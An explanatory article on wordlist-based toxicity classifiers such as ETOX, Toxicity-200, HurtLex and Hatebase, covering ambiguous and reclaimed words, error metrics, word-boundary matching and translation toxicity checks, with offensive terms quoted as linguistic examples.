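# Wordlist-based toxicity classifiers and words whose offensiveness depends on context

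## What a toxicity classifier decides, and what a wordlist can tell it

A toxicity classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of text is toxic, which roughly means profane, insulting, pornographic, hateful or threatening. The simplest kind uses a wordlist, a list of words and short phrases that its makers regard as signs of toxicity. The program flags any sentence that contains an entry from the list.

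A program that only checks whether a sentence contains "prick" must classify a tenant's "My landlord is a prick" and a nurse's "You should feel nothing but a small prick" the same way, though only the tenant's sentence is an insult. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used the nurse's sentence as an example of a harmless sentence containing a listed word. It appeared in their instructions to linguists who were checking the output of ETOX, Meta's open-source classifier, which matches sentences against wordlists for 200 languages. Removing "prick" from the list would stop the program from flagging the nurse's sentence, but the program would then miss the tenant's insult.

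Costa-jussà and colleagues separate wordlist entries that they consider toxic wherever they occur, such as "asshole", from context-dependent entries like "prick" and "tits", which are toxic in some sentences and harmless in others.

### What counts as toxic

Researchers do not agree on a definition of toxicity. A widely used one comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, a free service that has scored comments since 2017. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Redefining Toxicity*, object that people differ over what is rude, so even "I don't like you" will divide the annotators who label examples. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, add that Jigsaw's annotation scheme did not follow the public definition,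 because a rude comment counted as toxic even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave.

Meta's translation researchers define toxicity more by vocabulary. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) counts profanity as toxic, along with language that may incite hate, violence or abuse against a person or group. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) spelled out a similar definition for annotators listening to short recordings in 30 languages. Its categories were profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, and violent or bullying language. It told them to ignore ordinary slang ("cops"), hatred of things ("I hate this movie!") and crude words aimed at nobody ("school sucks!").

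The MuTox annotators also had to say whether the toxicity lay in a specific word or phrase, or in an aggressive tone, a raised voice or a threat. The first kind is called lexical toxicity, and it is the only kind a wordlist can detect. A reasonable wordlist would miss "It would be a shame if something happened to your family", a threat made entirely of harmless words, and "Women, back to the kitchen!", an example from Berezin and colleagues.

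Berezin and colleagues define toxicity as the stress that speech causes by going against the accepted norms of an interaction, rather than as a property of words. By this definition, a profane message in Chinese has low toxicity if the recipient can't read Chinese. If they are right, a wordlist is at best a rough proxy for toxicity. Even if they are wrong, a match is only evidence of toxicity, and a match on "asshole" is much stronger evidence than a match on "prick".

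The main alternative to a wordlist is a learned classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score whole sentences. It can use the words around "prick" to judge whether the word is offensive, and it can catch a threat that contains no listed word, but its users may struggle to find out why it gave a particular score. Anyone can look up the wordlist entry that caused a flag, and a wordlist can be used for a language that has no labelled examples.

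Toxicity classifiers do several jobs, of which comment moderation is the best known. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the New York Times. They also sorted 223 research papers by how each used the service. Fifty used it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models, mostly by scoring their output. Developers of translation systems look for added toxicity, meaning toxicity in a translation that was absent from the source, as when a system turned the English "gangly" into a Catalan word for "bastard". Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms turning to large language models that apply a written policy.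 The consequences of a false alarm depend on the job, since a commenter may complain when a harmless post disappears, but nobody does when a filter drops a harmless page from a training set.

### One spelling, several senses

A sense is one of the meanings of a word form. A word is polysemous when it has several related senses, like "lamb" the animal and "lamb" the meat. Homonymy occurs when unrelated meanings share a form, as with the bank of a river and the bank that holds money.

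Homonymy and polysemy are hard to tell apart. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, points out that speakers disagree about which senses are related, and that senses with a common origin may no longer seem related to anyone. Some researchers would instead classify words by how the mind stores them, with separate entries for homonyms and a single entry for a polysemous word. That test would reclassify many traditional cases of polysemy as homonymy. The distinction makes no difference to a program that compares letters, and in toxicity detection it is convenient to call both kinds of word "polysemous".

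Slurs can also share a spelling with harmless words. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors, and 30 of them use a slur's spelling in a sense unrelated to the slur, such as "I had this queer feeling we were being watched."

In sentences like this one, the neighbouring words usually show which sense is meant, so the problem can be partly fixed within the list itself. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on the Meta translation project that produced ETOX's wordlists, suggests replacing an ambiguous single word with longer phrases that are much more likely to be toxic. For example, a list might replace "prick" with "you prick". This doesn't help when the relevant context is more than a word or two away, as it often is.

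### When the sense stays the same

Context can also change how offensive a word is without changing its dictionary meaning. People quote offensive words, reclaim slurs used against them, and swear without meaning to offend.

Quotation rests on what philosophers call the use–mention distinction. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" only mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, applied the distinction to counterspeech, the replies in which people rebut hateful or false posts. Such replies can hardly avoid repeating some of what they rebut. Across 1,826 pairs of post and reply, the longest shared run of words averaged 3.44 words, so a longer phrase on the list would often match the rebuttal as well as the abuse. Skipping text in quotation marks would not be enough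 either, since people writing informally often leave the marks out.

Reclaimed slurs are words that outsiders have used to oppress a group and that its members have taken up as signs of identity and solidarity. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) adopts a theory that treats reclamation as polysemy, with one reclaimed sense for comradeship inside the group and another for pride in belonging to it. The theory fits some cases very well. For example, *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes a misogynistic slur that has become a term of praise, roughly "amazing". It is still practical to separate reclaimed use from the nurse's "prick", because the reader needs to know who is speaking and to whom, and the sentence may not show it.

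Even members of the group can find this hard. Chance and colleagues collected 21 sets of labels from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators, each of whom labelled 100 texts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact values deserve little weight. By contrast, at least four out of five annotators accepted the intended label for 99.4% of the cases first written for *HATECHECK*. Röttger and colleagues had written those cases to be clear and had left out types of speech on which there was no consensus, but real posts are not selected in this way.

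Swearing can be friendly or merely emphatic. Pamungkas et al. compare two comments from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. One tells another user to "mind your own f*cking business", and the other says "f*cking genius. Thank you". The swear word means the same in both, but only the first comment is abusive. They also cite findings that swearing among friends can strengthen social bonds. Terms of abuse can be friendly in other languages too. *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language* (2023) gives the Hausa term of abuse "dan iska" as an example of banter and "dan shegiya" as an example of offence.

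Whether flagging the grateful programmer's sentence is a mistake depends on the definition of toxicity. The ETOX guidelines treat "fucking" as toxic regardless of context, so the flag is correct under them. Someone looking for hate speech or personal abuse would call it a false alarm. Two studies can therefore score the same wordlist differently on the same sentence without either making an error.

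*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) measured how the surrounding conversation affects whether people judge a tweet abusive. Crowd workers labelled 8,018 tweets, once on their own and once with the tweets that came before them. They labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without the conversation and 800 (10%) with it. Tweets containing profanity often changed from abusive to not abusive. The share labelled abusive was 12% when annotators saw one earlier tweet and 6% when they saw more than five, although long threads may also differ from short ones in other ways. A program that reads one sentence at a time, whether it uses a wordlist or a learned model, can't use the earlier tweets that changed these labels.

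### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a wordlist classifier goes through 100 comments, of which human readers have judged 20 toxic and 80 harmless. The numbers are invented.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The ten harmless comments the classifier flagged are false positives, and the five toxic ones it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75%.

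Two other measures, with easily confused names, also use the ten false positives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that are flagged, which is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. It matters to people who write harmless comments, because it is their chance of being flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged comments that are harmless, which is 10 out of 25, or 40%, and it always equals 1 minus precision. Moderators who review flagged comments will care about this rate, because the harmless ones should not be in their queue.

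The false positive rate and the false discovery rate can differ greatly when toxicity is rare. If only 200 of 10,000 comments are toxic, a classifier with the same 75% recall and 12.5% false positive rate flags 150 toxic comments and 1,225 harmless ones. Its false discovery rate rises from 40% to 89%, although the classifier itself hasn't changed. A false discovery rate therefore means little without a rough idea of how much of the text was toxic.

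Learned classifiers usually give a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a sentence counts as toxic. Alastruey and colleagues avoid that choice by reporting ROC AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic sentence a higher score than a random harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

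A wordlist can also have a ROC AUC if a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. In 15 × 70 = 1,050 of them, the classifier flagged only the toxic comment. Another 500 are ties, which count half: 150 with both comments flagged and 350 with neither. The ROC AUC is therefore (1,050 + 250) / 1,600, or about 0.81. ROC AUC is not the share of correct verdicts, and here it is respectable even though two in five of the classifier's flags are wrong.

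Costa-jussà and colleagues report an "FP Rate" for ETOX in each language, but the figure is a false discovery rate because they divide the false positives by the number of flagged sentences. For Western Persian, ETOX flagged 1,192 of 472,991 translations. A native speaker judged the listed word harmless in 427 of the flagged translations, so the reported rate is 427 / 1,192, or 35.8%. If every unflagged translation was harmless, the standard false positive rate was about 0.09%.

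Later studies use the standard measure, the false positive rate. Gligorić and colleagues report the share of harmless counterspeech that a system would censor, and *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports the rate separately for harmless comments with and without offensive terms. Every example in *SLAyiNG* is harmless, so the share that a classifier flags is its false positive rate. This is 7.81% for the filter behind Dolma, a collection of training text for language models, and 31.16% for HateBERT, a hate speech model. HateBERT's rate is not comparable to the 35.8% for Persian, which was calculated the ETOX way. That calculation would make both *SLAyiNG* figures 100%, because none of the examples are toxic.

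## How the lists are made and how many languages they cover

The choice of words largely determines how often a wordlist flags harmless sentences. Toxicity-200, the set of lists that ETOX uses, began with a single English list. Most of the 200 languages lacked the labelled examples needed to train a classifier, but a professional translator can produce a list of about a hundred words.

### From one English list to 200

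The English list contained profanities, common insults, pornographic terms, frequent hate speech and expressions that people use to bully or silence others. It also contained words for body parts associated with sex, including the polite ones.

It is reasonable to check translations for anatomical words, even polite ones, because they can be serious mistakes. *No Language Left Behind* gives the example of a sentence about the dinosaur Hesperonychus, in which the system translated the Northern Kurdish word for "claw" as "penis". On a health forum, however, people use anatomical words on purpose. The Meta team noted that the lists would match Wikipedia pages on human biology, and warned readers not to assume that the lists were fit for moderating content.

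The translators worked in a template that the team revised during the project. The latest version listed each English entry with its domain (slur, sexual term, abbreviation and so on), part of speech, register, and a pointer to a dictionary definition of the toxic sense. A translator working on "prick" would therefore know not to translate it in the sense of a small hole.

Translators could add inflected forms of a word. Where the natural translation also had harmless senses, the team suggested using less ambiguous phrases of up to three words. The template had room for about forty toxic terms with no direct English equivalent, each with an explanation. The team asked for common word forms rather than archaic ones and let the translators decide whether to include deliberate misspellings, such as digits in place of letters. A second translator could then review the list and suggest changes.

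The team's latest safeguards included a one-hour training session for translators, and it is unclear how many lists the translators had finished by then. Translators could also refuse the work, because writing down obscenities might be unsafe in some countries.

Across the 200 languages, the lists have a mean of 271 entries and a median of 143, and range from 36 to 6,078. The mean is nearly twice the median because words in some languages take many different endings, and a list needs a separate entry for each form. The Czech list has 2,534 entries and the Polish list 2,004, but this doesn't mean that those languages have more distinct offensive words. The 36-entry list is a greater concern because it has fewer entries than the number of local terms a translator was allowed to add.

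### What gets lost or added in translation

Some English entries have no real equivalent in other languages. A translator who feels obliged to fill every row may then supply a phrase that nobody uses or an ordinary word that nobody finds offensive. To prevent this, the team first asked translators whether their language had a direct equivalent, to remind them that they could leave the row empty.

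Local insults with no English equivalent were harder to handle. The team found that unrestricted additions made the lists noisy, while limits caused friction. It mentions building each list entirely from native speakers' suggestions, but did not do this. Ethnic slurs are probably the worst case, because the groups that people insult differ between societies. A faithful translation of American slurs may include slurs for groups that are rarely insulted locally and omit slurs for those that are. For languages with few professional translators, the list may also reflect the outlook of one or two people.

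Translation can also make an unambiguous entry ambiguous. Many insults are everyday words for animals or body parts, so the correct translation of an English insult may be a word that people often use harmlessly.

Berbatova and Vasev (2026), in *Detecting Toxic Language*, manually reviewed all 299 entries in Toxicity-200's Bulgarian list. They had chosen Toxicity-200 over other lists because they thought it included only indisputably toxic words. They agreed that every entry could be toxic, but 32 also had an ordinary harmless sense, 32 were also medical terms, and 12 were also terms for minority groups. Allowing for overlaps, 67 or 68 entries, more than a fifth of the list, had at least one of these other uses.

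One of the 32 words with a harmless sense is "печка", which means "stove" and is also an insult for someone with dark skin. It doesn't obviously translate any English slur, so the translator may well have added it as a local insult. If so, the template worked as intended by bringing in a Bulgarian insult, but the list also flags every sentence about a stove.

Berbatova and Vasev kept the ambiguous words and used the same labels to derive two filters, one for family-friendly sites and one for discussion forums. The family filter allows only the listed words that have an ordinary harmless sense, so it would block 267 of the 299 entries. The forum filter also allows medical and minority terms and would block about 231. This is a sensible use of a list, but both filters allow "печка" even when it is an insult.

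### Lists that began somewhere else

HurtLex began as an Italian list of more than 1,000 "words to hurt" that the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies on intolerance and hate. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti turned his work into a computer-readable list of 1,072 words in 17 categories and then extended it to 53 languages. The categories include ethnic slurs and genitalia, but also plants, animals, professions and crimes, because De Mauro included neutral words that people can turn into insults.

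The extension relied on BabelNet, a network of linked dictionaries that connects each concept to the words for it in many languages. Looking up an Italian word there returns all of its senses, including ones unrelated to hate. "Finocchio", for example, is a station on the Rome metro, the vegetable fennel, and an offensive term for a gay man. Translating all three senses would have added words for fennel to the hate lists of 53 languages, so the researchers labelled the senses by hand before translating.

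They used these labels to make two versions. The conservative version translates only senses that are offensive in themselves. The inclusive version adds senses that people use metaphorically as insults, and senses with a clearly negative connotation, such as the main sense of "criminal". The researchers found the labelling difficult. In a pilot with three labels, two experts agreed on 87.6% of 200 senses. With four labels, two other experts agreed on 61%, and they most often disagreed about whether a sense had any insulting use.

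The conservative version deals with ambiguity in Italian, but a translation of the right Italian sense can still be ambiguous in another language. "Pansy", for example, would be a fair English translation of the offensive sense of "finocchio", but it is also a garden flower.

HurtLex is also much broader than a list of swear words. Bassignana and colleagues searched for its entries in 6,008 Italian tweets about immigration and ethnic minorities. Words from the crime category appeared in 45% of the tweets, and ethnic slurs in 7%. Words like "terrorismo" (terrorism) and "ladro" (thief) were less frequent in more aggressive or hateful tweets, whereas "bastardo" was more frequent in more offensive ones. Matching the whole list would flag a lot of news and political argument.

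Hatebase collected its vocabulary from volunteers. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that works to prevent mass atrocities, launched it in 2013 to monitor hate speech. Global Voices' *Is there any way to predict a genocide* reproduces the questions that contributors were supposed to ask themselves before adding a term: whether it referred to a specific group or was a general insult, whether people could use it maliciously, whether there were independent sources to cite, and whether finding it in a random tweet would mean anything. The first question would rule out general insults like "prick", and the last is a decent rough test for ambiguity.

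Crowd-sourcing should in principle find the local insults that translation misses, but it depends on who contributes. According to The Sentinel Project's *Hate in every language we need your help* (2018), Hatebase then had more than 1,100 terms in 90 languages, an average of about twelve per language, which is thin coverage for any language. Hatebase's *The Platform* later gave its coverage as more than 95 languages and 175 countries. On context, Hatebase called vocabulary "low-hanging fruit" and said it hoped to broaden its focus over time. Its operators retired the project in 2022, before that happened. They deleted the user data and stopped supporting the interface that other programs had used to query it. Hatebase remains online as an archive.

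The best-known list is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the stock-photo company Shutterstock made to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The company says it chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and acknowledges that the answer is subjective.

Blocking too many words from search suggestions does little harm, because a user can still type the whole word. But people have since used the list for other purposes, including filtering training text for language models, where a match can remove an entire page. *Negative words can be harmful*, a 2023 blog post, urges people to stop using the list, partly because it treats words such as "queer" as bad. The post offers a replacement, ToxicTrig, which separates harmless mentions of minorities ("gay", "Muslim") from minority terms that may be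 offensive and from general swear words. A user can see from these categories why a word is on the list, but not what it means in a given sentence.

IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, says the Shutterstock list covers over 25 languages and advises caution with word filters in any language. Shutterstock's list no longer has a maintainer, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges it with other lists from around the web. The successor has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its makers are still asking native speakers to review them. Merging quickly produces a long list, but it also carries over the mistakes in the source lists.

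### Harvesting a dictionary

Wiktionary's volunteer editors label many words and senses as derogatory, offensive or vulgar. A program can collect the labelled words and their definitions automatically.

In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) compiled wordlists for hate speech in English, French and Greek. They started with 11,310 English terms, 3,749 French and 965 Greek, then removed those that did not demean a particular group, leaving 3,904, 1,644 and 288 respectively. Each entry describes the term's harmless and offensive senses, names the characteristic it targets and links to its source. The entry for the Greek "αδελφή", for example, records that the word can mean a sister or a nun and is also a slur for a gay man.

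The Greek list was made more carefully than the English and French ones. Human experts filtered and categorised the Greek terms by hand, while the English and French lists relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under human supervision. The model also wrote the descriptions in all three languages. Two legal professionals then reviewed every Greek entry but only a tenth of the English and French ones. They found over 90% of the model's output satisfactory and said most of the rest needed only minor corrections.

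Lists of offensive English words seem to differ widely in what they include. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, pooled nine sources for an English lexicon, including 8,228 entries from HurtLex, 2,589 from Hatebase and 7,082 from Wiktionary. The nine sources had about 30,000 entries in total, and 21,263 remained after merging. If the sources had largely agreed, the merged list would have been much closer in length to the longest source, which has 8,478 entries. Spelling variants and plurals explain some of the gap.

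After cleaning, Franzese and colleagues had 6,696 words with usable Wiktionary entries. At least 2,503 of these, or 37%, had both a sense labelled derogatory or offensive and a neutral one. That may overstate the problem, since a language model given only the definitions classified 522 of the 2,503 as having both offensive and inoffensive meanings. They then narrowed the set to 19 words whose offensive sense had developed alongside an older harmless one, such as "snowflake", "tart" and "ratchet", and recorded 117 senses for them, 73 of them neutral. They complain that most existing lists reduce an entry to a bare word or a crude label. Their own reduction from 21,263 candidates to 19 finished entries suggests that more detailed entries are hard to produce.

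| List | Starting point | Languages and size | What an entry records | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity-200 | English list, translated | 200 languages, median 143 entries | Word or short phrase | Public |
| HurtLex | Italian list, extended through BabelNet | 53 languages, 1,072 Italian words | Word, part of speech, category | Public, with separate revisions for some languages |
| Hatebase | Volunteers' submissions | 95+ languages, 2,589 entries in the pool for HALTT | Term and group targeted | Retired in 2022, archive only |
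| "Dirty, Naughty" list | Shutterstock's search filter | 25+ languages | Word or short phrase | Unmaintained; successor awaits review |
| *Explain the Flag* vocabularies | Wiktionary labels | English 3,904, French 1,644, Greek 288 | Offensive and harmless senses, group targeted | New in 2026 |

### Does Toxicity-200 work in 200 languages?

There are 200 lists, but Costa-jussà and colleagues at Meta left out 36 languages when they used the lists to study added toxicity. They excluded 27 of these because their program could not reliably tell where one word ended and the next began. All 27 are languages of South or Southeast Asia, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Burmese and Thai. The lists for these languages may be good, but they are of little use for running ETOX.

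Another seven were excluded because their translations had faults, such as unknown characters or leftover English, that interfered with a separate analysis of where the toxicity came from. Their exclusion is not evidence against their wordlists. The seven include Japanese, Korean and Hungarian, as well as two entries for Tamasheq, a Tuareg language, one in Latin letters and one in the Tifinagh script. The total of 200 therefore counts some languages more than once.

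Only Pangasinan, spoken in the Philippines, and Igbo, which has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria, were dropped because of their lists, which contained too many context-dependent entries to be useful.

The researchers also say they removed any language in which ETOX flagged more than 5% of translations, on the grounds that the list must be malformed. They don't say how many languages this affected. Taking 36 from 200 already gives the 164 languages in the study, so the rule may just describe some of the exclusions above. The test is crude because a list full of ambiguous words passes if those words are rare in the test sentences, and so does a list missing most of the local insults.

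Among the 164 remaining languages, ETOX flagged more than 2% of translations in six: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. The researchers could not tell whether the translations were worse in these languages or the lists were more sensitive. Answering that requires native speakers, who checked the results in only eight languages, counting Chinese twice for its two scripts.

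In those checks, the linguists read up to 300 unflagged translations per language, but they were supposed to report only missing forms of words already on the list, such as plurals, and to ignore local insults that the list lacked altogether. Toxicity-200 offers a starting list in 200 languages, and Meta's own program could use 164 of them in this study. It is still largely unknown how much of each language's toxic vocabulary the lists contain.

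### What native speakers change

Native speakers have spent years correcting HurtLex and adding what automatic translation left out. *Multi-word Expressions for Abusive Speech Detection in Serbian* (Stanković, Jokić and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on adding abusive phrases, because a list of single words misses insults that only work as a phrase. *Cleansing & expanding the HURTLEX(el) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words* (Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues, 2022) presents a cleaned list of 737 offensive Greek words, sorted by context, reference and theme, including social and cultural themes that De Mauro's 17 categories don't cover. Even the Italian entries needed work, and *An Italian lexical resource for incivility detection in online discourses* (Tontodimamma, Fontanella and colleagues, 2022) gives every headword a score for how offensive it is, so that a mild insult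 can count for less than a slur.

More recent work on under-resourced languages has gone in two directions. The first is to combine existing word lists. The *Multilingual Toxic Lexicon* (2024) supplied word lists for a competition in rewriting toxic sentences politely, and was extended in 2025 to more languages, including Tatar and Hebrew. It merges earlier lists and adds words from Toxicity-200. This gives Tatar researchers a starting list, but any poor translation in Toxicity-200 can now also appear in the lexicon, where researchers may mistake it for independent confirmation.

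The other approach starts from sentences in the language itself. For *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá*, Agbeyangi (2026) compiled 178 toxic sentences in each language and paired each with a polite version. The sentences include culturally specific slurs, proverbs, sarcasm and mid-sentence switches into English. Someone working from an American list would be unlikely to find most of this material. Native speakers annotated the sentences and adjusted the boundaries between offensive, merely informal and neutral speech. Lexicon-guided word replacements then helped to rewrite new sentences. But 178 sentences can contain only a small part of a language's abusive vocabulary, so the method gains local accuracy but loses breadth.

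Native speakers can also disagree about how toxic a word is. While labelling the Bulgarian entries, Berbatova and Vasev noticed that annotators of different generations judged some words differently. They say their final labels mainly reflect their own views, those of one Millennial and one member of Generation Z, so an older Bulgarian might well have produced a different list.

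## How matching turns a list into a verdict

A program with a wordlist still needs a rule for deciding whether an entry occurs in a sentence. The rule in ETOX is short enough to write out in full:

```
check(sentence, wordlist):
    text = lowercase(sentence)
    found = []
    for each entry in wordlist:
        if entry occurs in text with a boundary on both sides:
            add entry to found
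    if found has at least one entry: flag the sentence
    report found
```

A boundary is a space, a punctuation mark, or the start or end of the sentence. Lowercasing lets the entry "prick" match "Prick" and "PRICK". An older and cruder rule ignores boundaries and flags a sentence if the letters of an entry occur anywhere in it, even inside a longer word. This is the substring rule. Here are both rules with a list of just two entries, "ass" and "prick":

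| Sentence | Substring rule | ETOX rule | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My assistant plays bass. | Flagged | Not flagged | No |
| My landlord is a prick. | Flagged | Flagged | Yes |
| You should feel nothing but a small prick. | Flagged | Flagged | No |

Costa-jussà and colleagues illustrate the ETOX rule with "assistant" and "bass". Both contain "ass", but ETOX ignores them because an "i" follows it in "assistant" and a "b" comes before it in "bass". Checking word boundaries makes no difference to the two sentences with "prick".

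### The Scunthorpe problem

Programmers call it the Scunthorpe problem when a filter flags a harmless word because of the letters inside it. In April 1996 AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. People in Penistone have had similar trouble with their email. A Scottish man named Craig Cockburn could not use his surname at Hotmail in 2004. His job title also caused problems at work because "specialist" contains "Cialis", a drug that spammers often advertise. Filters that replace words instead of blocking them have turned "classic" into "clbuttic". As recently as October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium cited automatic filters as a main reason for renaming its fictional god Shub-Niggurath.

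One way to prevent false matches is an allowlist of harmless words for the filter to skip, but somebody has to think of each word in advance or add it after a complaint. Boundary matching is better because it needs no allowlist. It matches only whole words, so "Penistone" doesn't match the listed word "penis".

People also use the name "Scunthorpe problem" for mistakes that boundary matching can't prevent. In 2006 a Manchester man's emails objecting to a planning application never reached his council, because they mentioned an "erection". In 2011 council software flagged a Dudley councillor's email about faggots, a local kind of meatball. Both filters had matched a whole word. ETOX would make the same mistake if such a word was on its list, and allowlisting the word would let its offensive uses through too.

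Boundary matching also misses offensive words that contain a listed word. With the entries "ass" and "prick", the substring rule catches "dumbass", "assholes" and "pricks", while ETOX catches each of them only if the list includes it separately.

### Every form of the word

This drawback is small in English, but in languages like Czech, whose words take many endings, a list can easily omit a form. Costa-jussà and colleagues had linguists look for such gaps. The linguists found forms missing from the lists in 8 of 276 unflagged French translations and 7 of 279 Basque ones, but none in the Spanish, Catalan, Persian or Kinyarwanda samples.

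MinTox is a method that makes a translation system try again when it has added a toxic word. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating "I have friends who are shaggy spouses" into Russian. The system's first translation contained "шлюхи", meaning "whores". MinTox banned that word, and the second translation contained "шлюхами", the same noun in a different grammatical case. The list lacked that form, so the new translation passed, although it was just as insulting and no longer grammatical.

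Instead of listing every form of a word, a program can reduce each word to its dictionary form before matching, so that one entry covers them all. This keeps the list short, but sometimes only the removed ending distinguishes a harmless word from an offensive one. "The nurse pricked my finger" contains no listed word until the program reduces "pricked" to "prick". A list with only the plural "tits" doesn't match "tit for tat" unless the entry is reduced to "tit". A program that also identified parts of speech could distinguish the verb "prick" from the noun, but it would need a grammatical analyser for each language, and many of the 200 languages don't have a reliable one.

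Lowercasing can cause the same sort of error. The Catalan word "pet" means "fart", and ETOX flagged a translation containing a capitalised "Pet" that a native speaker judged harmless. Capital letters would have helped here, but a program that relied on them would miss insults at the start of a sentence or in a comment typed in capitals.

### Where one word ends

ETOX also relies on finding the boundaries between words. Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese are normally written without spaces between words, so an entry in the middle of a sentence has letters on both sides and the rule will usually miss it. Dropping the boundary requirement would bring back the Scunthorpe problem in a worse form, since an entry could then match the end of one word joined to the start of the next.

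The ETOX study left out 27 languages because of problems with word division. Most of them, including Hindi, Bengali and Nepali, put spaces between words, so missing spaces can't be the whole explanation. Costa-jussà and colleagues say only that splitting the text at "non-word characters" did not separate the words properly. A likely cause is that many programming tools don't count the vowel signs of Indian scripts as parts of words. The Hindi word for "book", किताब, has two of these signs. A program that treated them as boundaries would cut the word into three separate consonants, and a short entry could then match in the middle of an unrelated word.

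If so, ETOX should flag too much in these languages. Meta's researchers found that it did in some of them when they used it for *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a report on a system that translates speech and text. They excluded Nepali, Assamese, Burmese and Igbo because of over-detection, which they attributed to word division and inconsistencies in the lists.

Meta's researchers tried to solve the problem with SentencePiece, a program that learns from a large body of text how to split sentences into frequently occurring pieces. Translation models already use it, and it doesn't depend on spaces. The researchers split both the sentences and the wordlists this way so that they could compare the pieces, but Costa-jussà and colleagues report that this did not solve the problem for the 27 languages.

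SentencePiece picks pieces by frequency, so a piece need not be a word. It may cut "assigned" after the third letter, in which case the entry "ass" matches and the Scunthorpe problem recurs. It may also cut the same word in different ways. The Catalan "porqueria" ("crap") can become por + quer + ia or por + qu + eria, and an entry cut one way will not match the word cut the other way. When MinTox banned one division of "porqueria", the translation system produced the word through another. In Costa-jussà and colleagues' Catalan test of MinTox, "porqueria" accounted for 18 of the 21 toxic matches that remained.

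A tool designed to find whole words would probably do better. Such tools exist for Thai and Chinese, but each is built for one language, and ETOX is appealing largely because a single program covers 200 languages.

### Comparing a translation with its source

To look for added toxicity, developers of translation systems usually run ETOX on both the source sentence and its translation, using the wordlist for each language. In *SeamlessM4T*, a translation has added toxicity if ETOX finds more toxicity in it than in the source.

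In an example from *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023), a system translated "I have friends who are dreadlocked grandfathers" into Spanish as "Tengo amigos que son abuelos con tetas", or "grandfathers with tits". The English sentence has no wordlist matches and the Spanish translation has one, so the rule correctly reports added toxicity.

But a mistake in either list can make the comparison wrong. Suppose a system correctly translates "The stove is hot" into Bulgarian. The translation may contain "печка", which is on the Bulgarian list because it is also a slur. There is no reason to include "stove" on the English list. The count is 0 for the English sentence and 1 for the Bulgarian, so the rule reports a correct translation as a serious error.

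The rule can also miss a serious error. If a system translated the nurse's "small prick" with an obscene word for a penis, the source and the translation would each have one match. The rule would detect no added toxicity, although developers want to find this sort of blunder.

MinTox applies a stricter version of the rule while the system is translating:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
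2. ETOX checks the translation. If it finds nothing, the translation stands.
3. If it finds a match, ETOX checks the source. If the source also has a match, the translation stands.
4. If the source has no match, MinTox bans the matched word and the system translates again.

Because of step 3, MinTox leaves a translation unchanged if its source contains any listed word, even if the translation contains several more.

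Banning a word does not guarantee that its replacement will be inoffensive. The system first translated "hunky grandma" into Catalan using a word for "idiot". With that word banned, it used "burra" (donkey), which is also an insult but was not on the list. The Spanish equivalent, "burro", appeared as an insult 16 times after MinTox was applied, and ETOX missed all 16.

Meta used the same list to remove toxic words and to measure how many remained, so any insult missing from the list made the method look better than it was. Costa-jussà and colleagues checked this by hand for Spanish and Catalan. In Spanish, the number of sentences with real toxicity that ETOX detected fell from 826 to 59. Adding the 17 that ETOX missed after MinTox, including the 16 with "burro", gives 76, so the improvement was still large. They did not check the other languages by hand, so an unlisted insult could have gone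 unnoticed there.

### Matching words in speech

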